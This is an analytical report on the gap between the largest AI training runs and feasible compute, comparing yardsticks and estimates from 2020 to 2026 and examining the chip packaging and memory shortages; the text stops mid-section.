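Even a careful estimate of the largest feasible run involves a good deal of judgement. In its 2024 study of scaling, Epoch AI projected that American data centres would have about 30 gigawatts of power for AI by 2030. It guessed that the best-supplied company would control a third of this and could give 80% of its share to a single training run, which comes to about 8 gigawatts, or 26% of the total. If the company gave the run only half of its share, the estimate would fall to 5 gigawatts.

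### Five yardsticks

In 2020, Jones used a company's budget to judge how large a training run was feasible. Converting a budget into computing requires a price. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours (one H100 running for one hour) and cost $490 million, or about $2 per H100-hour. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 an hour, that would rent 5 billion H100-hours. At 35% utilisation, this is enough for about 6e27 FLOP, nearly thirteen times as much as Grok 4's training run used.

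A budget doesn't show whether anyone has the chips to rent out. If Anthropic had to build the data centre itself, at New Carlisle's cost of around $50,000 per H100 equivalent, $10 billion would pay for only 200,000 of them. They could perform about 6e26 FLOP in a hundred days, a tenth as much as renting would provide, because Anthropic would be paying for machines that last for years rather than for a hundred days of their use.

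The largest single site is a stricter measure, because its chips can all share a fast local network. Epoch AI estimates each site's power from satellite images, permits and company statements, then calculates how much computing that power supports with the chips the owner mostly uses. By this method, the largest site in June 2025 was New Carlisle, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents.

This measure leaves out training across several sites, which Epoch describes as uncommon, though developers have shown that it works on a smaller scale. It can also overstate what a developer would use for one model. Meta had a cluster of about 100,000 chips, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that the company trained Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest disclosed run of 2025, on only 32,000 H100s.

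A developer's fleet includes every chip it owns or rents, wherever the chip is. Epoch puts OpenAI's fleet at 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Most of those chips were already in use, and a run that used all of them would have to span many sites, which Transformer describes as less efficient. The fleet figure also excludes chips that a developer could take over from someone else.

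It isn't always clear which chips belong in a fleet. Microsoft ran OpenAI's models for its own customers on additional hardware, perhaps up to a quarter as much as OpenAI's own fleet. Epoch doesn't count this hardware as OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI didn't pay for it. OpenAI also may not have been able to move it to training.

The world's installed stock is the upper limit on what anybody could do with existing AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were in operation if new chips take three months to enter service. This limit does not account for ownership, and no company or government controls more than part of the stock. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also covers only the largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and does not subtract chips that their owners have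 retired.

A year's chip production shows how quickly the limit is rising. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so manufacturers must have sold about 13 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents that year. Google's supplier Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch's *Data Insights*. Those chips could repeat Grok 4's training run twelve times in a hundred days. Production figures leave out older chips, the time it takes to install new ones, and who could get them, since most chips have buyers before they leave the factory.

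### A worked example

An H100 performs about 3e21 FLOP in a hundred days at 35% utilisation. Multiplying by the number of chips gives the largest feasible run for the three yardsticks that count installed hardware:

Largest site, June 2025: 300,000 × 3e21 ≈ 9e26 FLOP

OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025: 1.7 million × 3e21 ≈ 5e27 FLOP

World's operating stock, end of 2025: 16 million × 3e21 ≈ 5e28 FLOP

The largest run with a published estimate is still Grok 4's, at about 5e26 FLOP. The slack is therefore a factor of about 2 for the largest site, 10 for OpenAI and 100 for the world. These figures can support either the claim that the frontier has almost no spare capacity or the claim that it has a hundredfold reserve, depending on whose chips one counts.

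An independent calculation gives a similar answer for a single site. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, found that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, the largest site for part of late 2025, could do about 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the 90 to 100 days GPT-4 took. That is about 1.5e27 FLOP, or three times Grok 4's training compute. The method above gives a lower figure for the same site, 1.1e27 FLOP, because it assumes the chips reach 35% of their peak speed, while Lee's figure implies nearly half.

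The dates in the worked example don't match. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, but the figures for OpenAI and the world are from the end of that year, when both had far more chips than in July. OpenAI had about 390,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024. If its fleet grew at a steady rate during 2025, it had around 820,000 in mid-2025, and its slack was 5. On the same assumption, the world had about 9 million, and its slack was between 50 and 60.

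Another way to correct the mismatch is to project the record training run forward to the end of 2025. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 1.1e27 FLOP by then, which gives a slack of about 5 for OpenAI and 45 for the world. Nobody has published such a run, but the two corrections agree closely enough to suggest that the original figures of 10 and 100 were about double what they should have been.

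The June 2025 figure for the largest site also slightly overstates what was feasible, since xAI must have started training Grok 4 some time before releasing it. According to Epoch, the largest site from February to June was xAI's Colossus 1, with about 200,000 H100 equivalents. That is enough for 6e26 FLOP in a hundred days, only 1.2 times as much as Grok 4's run used. xAI, which had the largest published run, therefore could not have done a much bigger one at its main site without training for longer.

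### Run length, utilisation and number format

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from assumptions about how a developer would use its chips. Epoch AI's 2024 study allowed for runs of two to nine months, but actual runs have mostly fallen in the lower half of that range. Meta took 72 days for Llama 3.1, and Epoch estimates that OpenAI took between 90 and 165 days for GPT-4.5.

Utilisation varies even more. Meta achieved about 40% with Llama 3.1, but The Information, citing a person who had seen an internal memo, reported that xAI was getting only about 11% from some 500,000 GPUs. That figure seems to cover all of those chips rather than a single well-prepared training run, so it probably understates what xAI could achieve in such a run. It still shows how far a large fleet can fall short of its specifications.

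Number format accounts for another factor of two. Epoch defines an H100 equivalent by its 8-bit speed, while the worked example uses the 16-bit speed. Epoch believes the major laboratories now widely train with 8-bit numbers. If so, the example understates what they could do.

The table shows how the slack changes with these assumptions. Each row assumes a hundred-day run, 35% utilisation and 16-bit numbers, except for the change listed in the first column.

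| Assumption | Largest site | OpenAI's fleet | World's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the worked example | 1.8 | 10 | 97 |
| 60 days | 1.1 | 6 | 58 |
| 270 days | 5 | 28 | 260 |
| 11% utilisation | 0.6 | 3 | 30 |
| 8-bit numbers | 3.6 | 21 | 190 |
| 60 days and 11% utilisation | 0.3 | 2 | 18 |
| 270 days and 8-bit numbers | 10 | 56 | 520 |

A slack below 1 means the site could not have repeated Grok 4's run under those conditions. Under the most generous assumptions, the largest site's slack is only 10, so no reasonable choice of run length or number format gives a single mid-2025 data centre a hundredfold overhang. Reaching a hundredfold requires counting chips that belong to many companies.

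The published record has the same ambiguity. Dividing 5e26 FLOP by Epoch's 246 million H100-hours gives about 5.6e14 operations per second per chip. That is 56% of an H100's 16-bit peak, well above what Meta achieved, or 28% of its 8-bit peak, which is less surprising. Both inputs are largely based on public statements from xAI that Epoch calls vague, so they aren't enough to determine which format xAI used.

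### How long the developer has to prepare

Within a few weeks, a developer can only reassign or rent chips that are already running, and renting at short notice may be expensive. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google from October 2026 for $920 million a month. If these are Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as Epoch presumes, they are equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. Google would then pay around $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour, more than twice the price Epoch used for Grok 4. The same budget therefore buys a smaller run if the developer needs the chips quickly.

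A developer can order new chips and put up buildings in one to two years. Meta's Prometheus data centre had no computing power in September 2025. Epoch estimates that it had 92,000 H100 equivalents by mid-October and 760,000 by the end of May 2026, although Meta had begun construction much earlier. Meta plans a larger site, Hyperion, which Epoch expects to reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2028. On the worked example's assumptions, a hundred-day run there would use about 1.1e28 FLOP, or 22 times Grok 4's training compute.

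Given more time, the developer and its suppliers can also build chip factories and power stations. Epoch's 2024 study found that a company willing to pay for new power stations could obtain significantly more electricity if it planned three to five years ahead. The study estimated that a run of 2e29 FLOP, 400 times the size of Grok 4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. Most of the chips for such a run did not exist at the time of the study.

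At the end of 2025, nobody was going to train a model ten times the size of Grok 4 within the next month, but in 2028 Meta would be able to train one at Hyperion in about 45 days.

But a larger run in 2028 does not by itself show that there was an overhang in 2025, because the record will also have risen by then. If the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year, it will pass 22 times Grok 4 in the middle of 2027, before Hyperion reaches its planned size. A hundred-day run at Hyperion would then fall below the trend, and Meta would need 8-bit numbers, a longer run or a second site to keep up. Slack at a future date only makes sense relative to the largest run developers would otherwise have carried out by then, because a comparison with today's record counts ordinary growth as unused capacity.

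This also means that the slack can be smaller over a longer horizon. At the end of 2025, OpenAI could in principle have switched its fleet to training and immediately started a run ten times the size of the record. Over several years, though, the largest run can't keep growing fivefold annually if the supply of chips grows more slowly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The same estimates of chip supply may therefore be consistent with both a sudden jump and a later slowdown at the frontier.

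### Sources of error

Undisclosed training compute is the most serious problem because it affects every estimate of slack. If a developer had reached 3e27 FLOP by September 2026, as the trend suggested, any slack calculated from Grok 4 at that time would be six times too high. Epoch AI counts only publicly announced models whose training compute it can estimate, so its counts miss models that a company has not announced.

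Estimates of training compute for announced models can also span a very wide range. Epoch AI puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP, based on Anthropic's comment that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI labels its estimate of 1.5e26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4 as speculative.

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to tell where a training run ends. In this stage, which follows the initial training on text, the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever led to good results. The same model can go through this stage repeatedly. Suppose a developer spends 4e26 FLOP on initial training and 1e26 on reinforcement learning, then releases the model. A few months later, it spends another 4e26 on reinforcement learning for the same model and releases a successor. No single stage used more than 4e26 FLOP, but the successor took 9e26 in total.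 For a fleet that can perform 5e27 FLOP, the slack is about 12 if the run is measured by its largest stage and less than 6 if it is measured by the total.

The record training figure, 5e26 FLOP for Grok 4, may cover more than one continuous run. Epoch estimated it from what it knew about Grok 3 and assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. Some outside observers suspect that the two models share the same initial training. If so, the figure includes computation that xAI had already done for Grok 3, and the largest continuous run was smaller than 5e26 FLOP.

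Chips sold but not yet installed mostly affect the worldwide estimate. If new chips took six months to enter service, only about 12 million H100 equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, and the slack falls from about 100 to about 70. Counting every chip sold raises it to 120. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took only weeks. But Epoch also cites reports that overheating delayed many of Nvidia's GB200 systems for months in early 2025, after buyers had received them. Individual companies also own chips that aren't yet in use. Epoch estimates that only 74% of Meta's were running at the end of 2025.

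Data centres change so quickly that it can be unclear which one is largest. In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary page listed New Carlisle as the largest known site, with about 700,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch's documentation from the same month put SpaceX's two Colossus sites at 1.4 million in mid-2026, with about 280,000 at Colossus 1 and roughly 1.1 million at Colossus 2. The slack for a single site is therefore more than 50% larger using the documentation than using the summary page. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, so anyone adding up developers' fleets has to avoid counting those chips twice.

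Epoch expects its estimate of computing power for an individual site that has held the record to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value 80% of the time. That puts the slack of the largest site in June 2025 between 1.4 and 2.4, a much narrower range than different run lengths give.

Two chips with the same peak speed may not be equally useful. Epoch calls peak operations "an imperfect proxy" because a chip's actual performance can differ from its specifications. Epoch found that in one year the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its peak 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. That result is for inference, and whatever made the newer chips better may have helped training less. If it helped training as much, an H100 equivalent installed in 2026 could do more for a training run than one installed in 2025, and the slack in late 2026 would be larger than a count of H100 equivalents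 suggests.

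## How estimates of the gap changed from 2020 to 2026

Estimates of the gap made between 2020 and 2026 used different measures. Some considered what a company or a government could pay, and others how many chips existed. In 2024, Epoch AI examined what power supplies, chip factories and data would allow by 2030. The estimates range from about 10 times to 25,000 times, and much of that spread comes from the choice of measure.

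### Cotra's spending path, 2020

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that she used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation such a model would need, then projected how much a developer could buy each year. Her estimates of the computation needed ranged from about 1e28 FLOP, based on one human brain growing to adulthood, to about 1e41 FLOP, based on the evolution of every animal with neurons.

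Her projection of what developers could buy is the part relevant to the gap. Cotra expected training to scale up rapidly until 2025, when the most expensive run would cost $1 billion. After that, she projected that the cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She chose this ceiling by looking at megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. In 2020 the ceiling was about $200 billion, or 40,000 times Jones's price for GPT-3. At her rate of growth, the cost of a run would not reach it until around 2040.

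Cotra expected a training run in 2025 to cost $1 billion and assumed that a dollar would buy 4e17 FLOP, which implies a run of 4e26 FLOP. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5e26 FLOP. That is very close for a forecast of a 1,250-fold increase, although two errors cancelled out. Grok 4 cost about half as much as she expected, and each dollar bought about two and a half times as much computation as she had assumed.

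*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also judges that Cotra came close on spending and the price of computing. It says her big mistake was expecting algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when the actual rate was nearer 200%. That mistake affects her date for transformative AI but not her estimate of the largest training run anyone could afford.

Cotra's projected growth in training compute after 2025 looks too slow. She assumed that spending would double every two years and the price of computing would halve every two and a half, so the largest affordable training run would grow 1.9-fold a year and reach about 9e27 FLOP in 2030. In 2024, Epoch AI found that spending on training runs was growing about 2.5-fold a year, well above the 1.4-fold she assumed.

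### When the old trend would run out, 2022

OpenAI researchers found in 2018 that the largest training runs were doubling in size every 3.4 months, or growing more than elevenfold a year. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, took this growth as given and asked when a shortage of money or chips would stop it.

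Lohn and Musser priced this trend at Google's cloud rates, about $450 per petaflop/s-day. A training run that followed the trend would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021. By October 2022 it would have cost $3.5 billion, as much as the National Ignition Facility, an American fusion laboratory, and by June 2026 the cost would have passed the GDP of the United States. Halving the price of computing every two years would have delayed that last date only to May 2027.

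Lohn and Musser projected that chips would run out at about the same time. They estimated that 35 million accelerators went into data centres each year, and that by December 2025 a single training run that followed the trend would need every data centre accelerator in the world for three years. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it hadn't already. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* likewise describes slower growth at the start of the 2020s, and suggests that demand for the largest models was weakening.

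Lohn and Musser were right that the trend couldn't last. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the compute used in the largest training run doubled about every six months. If the old trend had continued, the largest run would have been some 3,000 times larger than Grok 4's by the end of 2025. But there was still room for a lot of growth at a slower rate. Lohn and Musser calculated that training a model with 100 trillion parameters would take 83,000 GPUs a year and cost over $2 billion, which they thought a nation-state could afford. At the speed they assumed for each GPU, that is about 4e26 FLOP, nearly as much as Grok 4, which a private company trained three and a half years later for about a quarter of the price.

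Lohn and Musser put the 83,000 GPUs at only 0.2% of a year's supply because they greatly overestimated the supply. They started from all of Nvidia's sales, including gaming cards, and assumed that data centres took 37% of the units because they provided 37% of the revenue. But data centre chips cost much more than gaming cards, as Lohn and Musser acknowledged in a note. Their method gives 28 million Nvidia chips a year for data centres, whereas Epoch AI later cited a figure of 2.64 million for 2022. Using Epoch AI's figure, the 83,000 GPUs were 2% to 3% of a year's supply. The error hardly affects their date for the end of the trend, because training runs that grow elevenfold a year make up a tenfold difference in supply in less than a year.

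### A $40 million run and trillion-dollar companies, 2023

In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, a participant in an online discussion estimated that the computing for a language model's final training run cost around $40 million. Big technology companies were worth about $1 trillion, or 25,000 times as much. The participant expected spending on training to rise dramatically within a few years, which would narrow the gap. Someone replied that this meant there was a very large overhang that would probably shrink. The first participant partly agreed, but suspected that a developer couldn't simply decide to spend $1 billion on computing.

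A company can't spend its market value on chips, so the figure of 25,000 greatly exaggerates what anyone could have trained. The doubt about spending $1 billion was more useful. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000, so $1 billion would have bought about 33,000 of them, enough for 1e26 FLOP in a hundred days, or five times GPT-4's training compute. No model with a published estimate exceeded that until Grok 3, almost two years later. The gap did shrink as predicted, though. Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, twelve times the cost quoted in 2023.

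### What Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030

In 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that developers could eventually reach about a million times GPT-4's effective compute within the expected limits of cost and hardware, and that private companies could pay for all of it. Effective compute includes the gains from better algorithms, so the hardware would have to grow much less than a millionfold.

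In August Epoch AI published a more detailed study of hardware and data, examining whether training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. Epoch estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow, with 80% confidence intervals.

| Limit | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power, across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100 equivalents for one run | 1e29 to 5e30 |
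| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | No supply involved | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Taking all four together, Epoch concluded that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, which used about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. The chips for such a run would cost around $200 billion.

A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger than Llama 3.1 405B's, but Epoch expected it to need only about 200 times as much power, or about 6 gigawatts. It assumed that chips would become four times as energy-efficient, that 8-bit arithmetic would double the efficiency again and that runs would last three times as long. Epoch also projected that American data centre capacity would grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI, of which a single company's training run might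 get 8.

Epoch started with the total output of advanced chips. It assumed that AI chip production would grow 30% to 100% a year, limited mainly by packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and that the chips would also get faster. On those assumptions, the world's stock of AI chips could perform between 2e30 and 4e31 FLOP a year by 2030.

Only part of that would be available for one run. Epoch used the same 26% as for power, which assumes that one laboratory has a third of the chips and gives 80% of them to training. The third was Google's estimated share at the start of 2024, and Epoch thought the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 40%. The 80% assumes that a developer's training compute grows fourfold in a year and that serving last year's model takes as much compute as training it did, which leaves four-fifths of the total for the new model. With runs of two to nine months, and taking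 the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale,

9e30 FLOP a year × 0.26 × 0.35 years ≈ 8e29 FLOP

which is close to the median of 9e29 that Epoch obtained by simulation.

Epoch estimated that the indexed web contained about 500 trillion tokens of text, some 30 times as many as the largest known training set. Developers usually enlarge a model in proportion to its data, so 30 times as much text supports 30 × 30 = 900 times as much computation, or about 8e28 FLOP. Images and video might add enough data to allow runs ten times larger than that. The estimate is very uncertain because nobody knows how much of this material is good enough to use, or how many tokens of text an image is worth; Epoch's guesses ranged from 2 to 290. Epoch left out text written by AI models, which could raise the limit further.

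**Latency.** During training, the chips process a large batch of text and update the model before starting the next batch. Each batch takes a minimum time that adding chips can't shorten, and making batches bigger stops helping beyond a certain size. The number of batches that fit into nine months therefore limits the size of the run. Epoch found that this limit was well above the others.

A run of 2e29 FLOP would be 4,000 times larger than the biggest runs of August 2024, which Epoch put at around 5e25 FLOP. Fourfold annual growth would reach almost exactly 2e29 FLOP by 2030. In Epoch's central estimate, developers would therefore have enough capacity to keep up with the trend, but no more.

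### How the assumptions have held up

Epoch's assumptions about chip production have been about right so far. Epoch assumed that the number of chips made would grow 30% to 100% a year and that each chip would get 44% faster every year. Together, these imply that the computing power of newly made chips grows 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year, and since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that rate continues, early in 2029 the world's stock will pass the roughly 385 million H100 equivalents implied by Epoch's median. Epoch also seems to have been right that developers would switch to 8-bit training.

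Epoch's assumptions about how much of the world's computing power one training run could use now look too generous. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used half of its computing power for research, and that half was only about 6% of the world's total. Replacing Epoch's 26% with 6% lowers its median estimate of the largest run the chip supply would allow from 9e29 to about 2e29 FLOP, which is just enough for the run Epoch thought feasible. Even the lower estimate assumes that the developer stops all its other experiments. A company could still gain a larger share of the world's computing power by 2030, or devote more of its chips to one model if it saw a good reason to.

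Epoch was too cautious about power. It deliberately assumed that supply would not exceed what utilities and independent analysts were forecasting, and estimated that AI in America would have 30 gigawatts by 2030. Patel expects data centre operators there to install about 20 gigawatts in 2026 alone. If he is roughly right, the country will pass Epoch's figure years early. Epoch also expected single sites to reach 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and New Carlisle had reached 1.1 gigawatts by September 2026.

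In 2024 Epoch didn't expect wafers to be the main limit, because it calculated that the 2 million H100s expected that year would use only about 5% of TSMC's 5-nanometre capacity. It thought Nvidia might eventually outbid Apple and other customers for most of TSMC's best wafers, but left this out of its main analysis. Contrary to Epoch's expectation, SemiAnalysis was describing a shortage of the wafers themselves two years later.

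Record training compute has roughly followed Epoch's path, as far as anyone outside the developers can tell. Fourfold growth a year from 5e25 FLOP in August 2024 gives about 1e27 FLOP by autumn 2026. Grok 4 was well ahead of that path in July 2025, and informal guesses about this year's largest models are close to it.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get?* estimated how large a training run the American government could fund if it spent as heavily as it did on Apollo. At the programme's peak, NASA received about 0.8% of American GDP, which would be $244 billion a year today. Epoch calculated that spending this much for three years would allow a hundred-day run of about 1.2e29 FLOP, or 240 times the size of Grok 4, which it described as about two years ahead of schedule. At four- to fivefold growth a year, a two-year lead means a run 16 to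 25 times larger than the record would otherwise have been by then, so even a programme on Apollo's scale would not produce a hundredfold lead over the trend.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* is less optimistic than the 2024 study that growth can continue at the same rate. It estimates how long investments of different sizes take. A developer can rent $30 million of GPUs almost immediately and buy up to $1 billion of them in about six months. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and a site costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three. At about $30 billion, the developer also has to wait for a chip factory to expand.

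A new site for a run ten times the size of Grok 4 would fall well beyond the end of that scale. It would need about 1.65 million H100 equivalents for a hundred days, which would cost more than $80 billion at New Carlisle's rate. A developer could avoid the wait only by using chips already running, as in the end-2025 example where OpenAI's fleet had a slack of 10.

The table gives the ratio of each estimate to the largest run at the time of the estimate. When an estimate is for a later year, the ratio therefore includes growth that would have happened anyway.

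| Date of estimate | Largest actual run, FLOP | Feasible run, FLOP | Yardstick | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 3e23 | 3e25 to 3e26 | Technology companies' budgets | 100 to 1,000 |
| 2020, for 2025 | 3e23 | 4e26 | $1 billion for one run | 1,250 |
| January 2022 | 2.5e24 | 4e26 | $2 billion from a government | 170 |
| April 2023 | 2e25 | None given | A company's market value | 25,000 (in money) |
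| August 2024 | 5e25 | 6e27 | A quarter of 2024's H100s | 120 |
| August 2024, for 2030 | 5e25 | 2e29 | Power, chips, data and latency | 4,000 |
| 2025, after three years | 5e26 | 1.2e29 | 0.8% of US GDP a year | 240 |
| End of 2025 | 5e26 | 5e27 | OpenAI's fleet | 10 |
| End of 2025 | 5e26 | 5e28 | World's working AI chips | 100 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 5e26 | 6e27 | Anthropic's computing budget for the quarter | 13 |

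The January 2022 figure for the largest run is for PaLM, which Google released that April. The last four rows use Grok 4, and their ratios would be lower if somebody had trained a larger model without disclosing it.

### Spare money and spare chips

The measure of the gap changes from row to row, so the table can't show whether the gap has really closed. That would require using the same measure throughout.

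The table shows how many times the largest training run at the time could have been repeated with $10 billion, and with a year's output of AI accelerators working on one model for a hundred days. $10 billion is a convenient amount because Jones estimates that Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about that much per quarter on research and long-lived assets in 2020. Anthropic spent nearly that much on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

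| Year | Largest run | Repeats for $10 billion | Repeats with a year's chip output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 2,000 | 110 to 220 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 250 | 70 to 230 |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | 20 | 80 |

The money column is $10 billion divided by the cost of each run. For Grok 4 this gives 20, more than the 13 in the previous table, because Epoch's figures for that run imply utilisation above 35%.

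The chip column depends on rougher estimates. Jones's figures imply that Nvidia sold about 200,000 V100s to data centres in a year. Those chips could have repeated GPT-3's training 110 times in a hundred days, or 220 times if sales were twice as high. For 2023, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had shipped between 500,000 and 1.6 million H100s by the start of 2024. The 2025 figure is the roughly 13 million H100 equivalents that manufacturers sold that year.

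The 2024 study provides a further check. Its figure of 6e27 FLOP assumes that one laboratory has a quarter of the 2 million H100s that Nvidia might ship that year and runs them for six months with 8-bit numbers. Epoch explains this in a note, but mentions the figure beside the full 2 million, so readers could think it requires all of them. Under the same conditions, all 2 million could perform about 2.5e28 FLOP, 500 times as much as the largest runs of the time. With 16-bit numbers, a hundred days and 35% utilisation, as assumed for the other years, all 2 million could also perform 6e27 FLOP, or 120 times as much as the largest runs.

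The gap in money fell about a hundredfold between 2020 and 2025, while the gap in chips fell by less than a factor of three and may not have changed at all. This comparison somewhat understates the decline in the chip gap, because the figures for 2020 and 2023 count only Nvidia's chips, whereas the one for 2025 includes Google's and several other companies'. Google had about a third of the world's AI computing power at the start of 2024, so including all companies would raise the earlier ratios by perhaps half. If the largest run by the end of 2025 was an unpublished one of 1.1e27 FLOP, the 2025 ratio would also fall to about 35. With both corrections, the gap in chips would have shrunk between five- and ninefold, still far less than the gap in money.

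The chip ratio changed little because chip production grew almost as fast as the largest training runs. Between 2020 and 2025, the total computing power of the chips produced each year rose about 1,100-fold, while the computation used in the largest run rose about 1,600-fold. In each of those years, the largest run used around 1% of the computation that year's new chips could perform in a hundred days.

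But the other 99% has become far more expensive to buy. A year's worth of V100s would have cost about $2 billion in 2020, or 5% of what Google alone was spending each year on research and long-lived assets. The chips sold in 2025 would cost nearly $200 billion, even at half the 2024 price of an H100.

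## What the accelerator shortages of 2023 to 2025 show

The largest training runs used only about 1% of the computation that a year's new chips could have performed in a hundred days, but it is less clear whether a developer could have obtained much of the rest. Buyers complained of shortages from 2023 onwards, which suggests that the supply of chips limited the size of training runs.

A shortage only means that customers want more chips than suppliers can deliver at the going price. A developer determined to do a larger training run might still have outbid its rivals or taken chips away from other work.

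### Packaging ran short in 2023

The shortage of H100s in 2023 came from a lack of capacity for CoWoS packaging, one step in their manufacture. On its earnings call that July, TSMC (2023) said it could make enough wafers for AI customers, but its packaging capacity was very tight and it struggled to supply everything they needed. C.C. Wei, the chief executive, planned to double that capacity in 2024 and expected the shortage to ease towards the end of that year.

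TSMC probably had spare wafer capacity at the time. On the same call, it forecast that its 2023 revenue would fall by about 10%, and Wei agreed with an analyst that demand looked weak for almost every use of chips except AI.

In September 2023, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said that the company was meeting about 80% of its customers' packaging needs and that demand had tripled within a year (TechPowerUp, 2023). He thought new capacity would relieve the shortage in a year and a half, or by the spring of 2025.

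If TSMC had cut every order by a fifth, a developer that wanted 25,000 H100s would have received 20,000. Its next model would have been 20% smaller or taken 25% longer to train. Either effect is much smaller than a tenfold or hundredfold gap. But orders don't reliably show how many chips customers could have used. Some customers may have asked for less than they wanted because they knew they wouldn't get it, while others may have asked for more in the hope of a larger allocation. An analyst on the July call asked how TSMC could tell whether the demand was real when customers were booking capacity so aggressively. Liu replied that nobody could extrapolate the "short-term frenzy" to the long term.

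Wei also said that customers most wanted assurance of supply. This suggests that some would have paid more for guaranteed delivery, and that TSMC was rationing capacity rather than raising prices until demand fell.

### How long the packaging shortage lasted

TSMC kept postponing the date by which it expected supply to catch up with demand. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that by July 2024 Wei expected supply to stay tight through 2025 and hoped it would match demand in 2025 or 2026. That October, TSMC told analysts that it had more than doubled its packaging capacity within a year and would probably double it again, but that this was "still not enough".

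The delay occurred even though TSMC was building more capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip component data collects industry estimates of TSMC's year-end CoWoS capacity. The last column shows growth between the midpoints of the ranges.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 | 2.6-fold |
| 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 | 1.9-fold |
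| 2026 (expected) | 90,000 to 110,000 | 1.4-fold |

TSMC therefore increased its capacity almost fivefold in two years. Most of the increase must have come from sites it already had or was building, because entirely new plants take longer. AnandTech's *TSMC* (2023) reports that a packaging plant TSMC had recently announced, costing nearly $2.9 billion, was rumoured to open only in 2027.

Advanced packaging was also a small business for TSMC, bringing in 7% to 9% of its revenue at a profit margin slightly below the company's average, according to TrendForce (2024). TSMC had less to gain from packaging itself than from the wafers that customers would buy once they could get them packaged.

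Epoch's data suggest that the worst of the shortage was over by the second quarter of 2025, nearly two years after Wei first described it and close to the date Liu had given. But in July 2025, TSMC (2025) said it was still trying to "narrow the gap" between supply and demand for CoWoS, and Wei was careful not to promise that the two would balance. A year later he still called capacity extremely tight, according to DigiTimes' *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*.

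Both accounts can be true because CoWoS is a family of processes. Epoch AI cites reports that stocks built up in mid-2025 for CoWoS-S, the version used for H100s and most other accelerators of the time. CoWoS-L, which Nvidia needed for its newer Blackwell chips, remained in short supply. The shortage that had limited H100 supply eased, but buyers of Blackwell chips still had to wait.

### Memory became scarce in 2025

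Epoch also estimates how much of the world's supply of each component went to the four largest American designers of AI chips: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It does this for every quarter of 2024 and 2025. First it estimates how many chips of each type the companies produced, using sales figures and adding chips that were still in stock or that export controls had made unsellable. Then it works out what those chips needed. For logic wafers the sum is

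wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × share of dies that work × share of packages that work)

The last term accounts for the expensive parts ruined when a package fails. Epoch assigns each component to the quarter in which the manufacturer probably used it. It estimates that packaging and memory were used about eight weeks before the finished chip was sold, and logic about ten weeks before.

Finally, Epoch divides this demand by the total supply. TSMC reports its revenue from each process but not the number of wafers it makes. In the last quarter of 2025 it earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers, which is about 400,000 wafers at roughly $20,000 each. TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced wafers, so world supply was about 445,000. For memory, Epoch divides a supplier's HBM revenue by its estimated market share. For CoWoS, it assumes that capacity grew steadily between the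 year-end figures in the table above.

The four designers' shares changed as follows.

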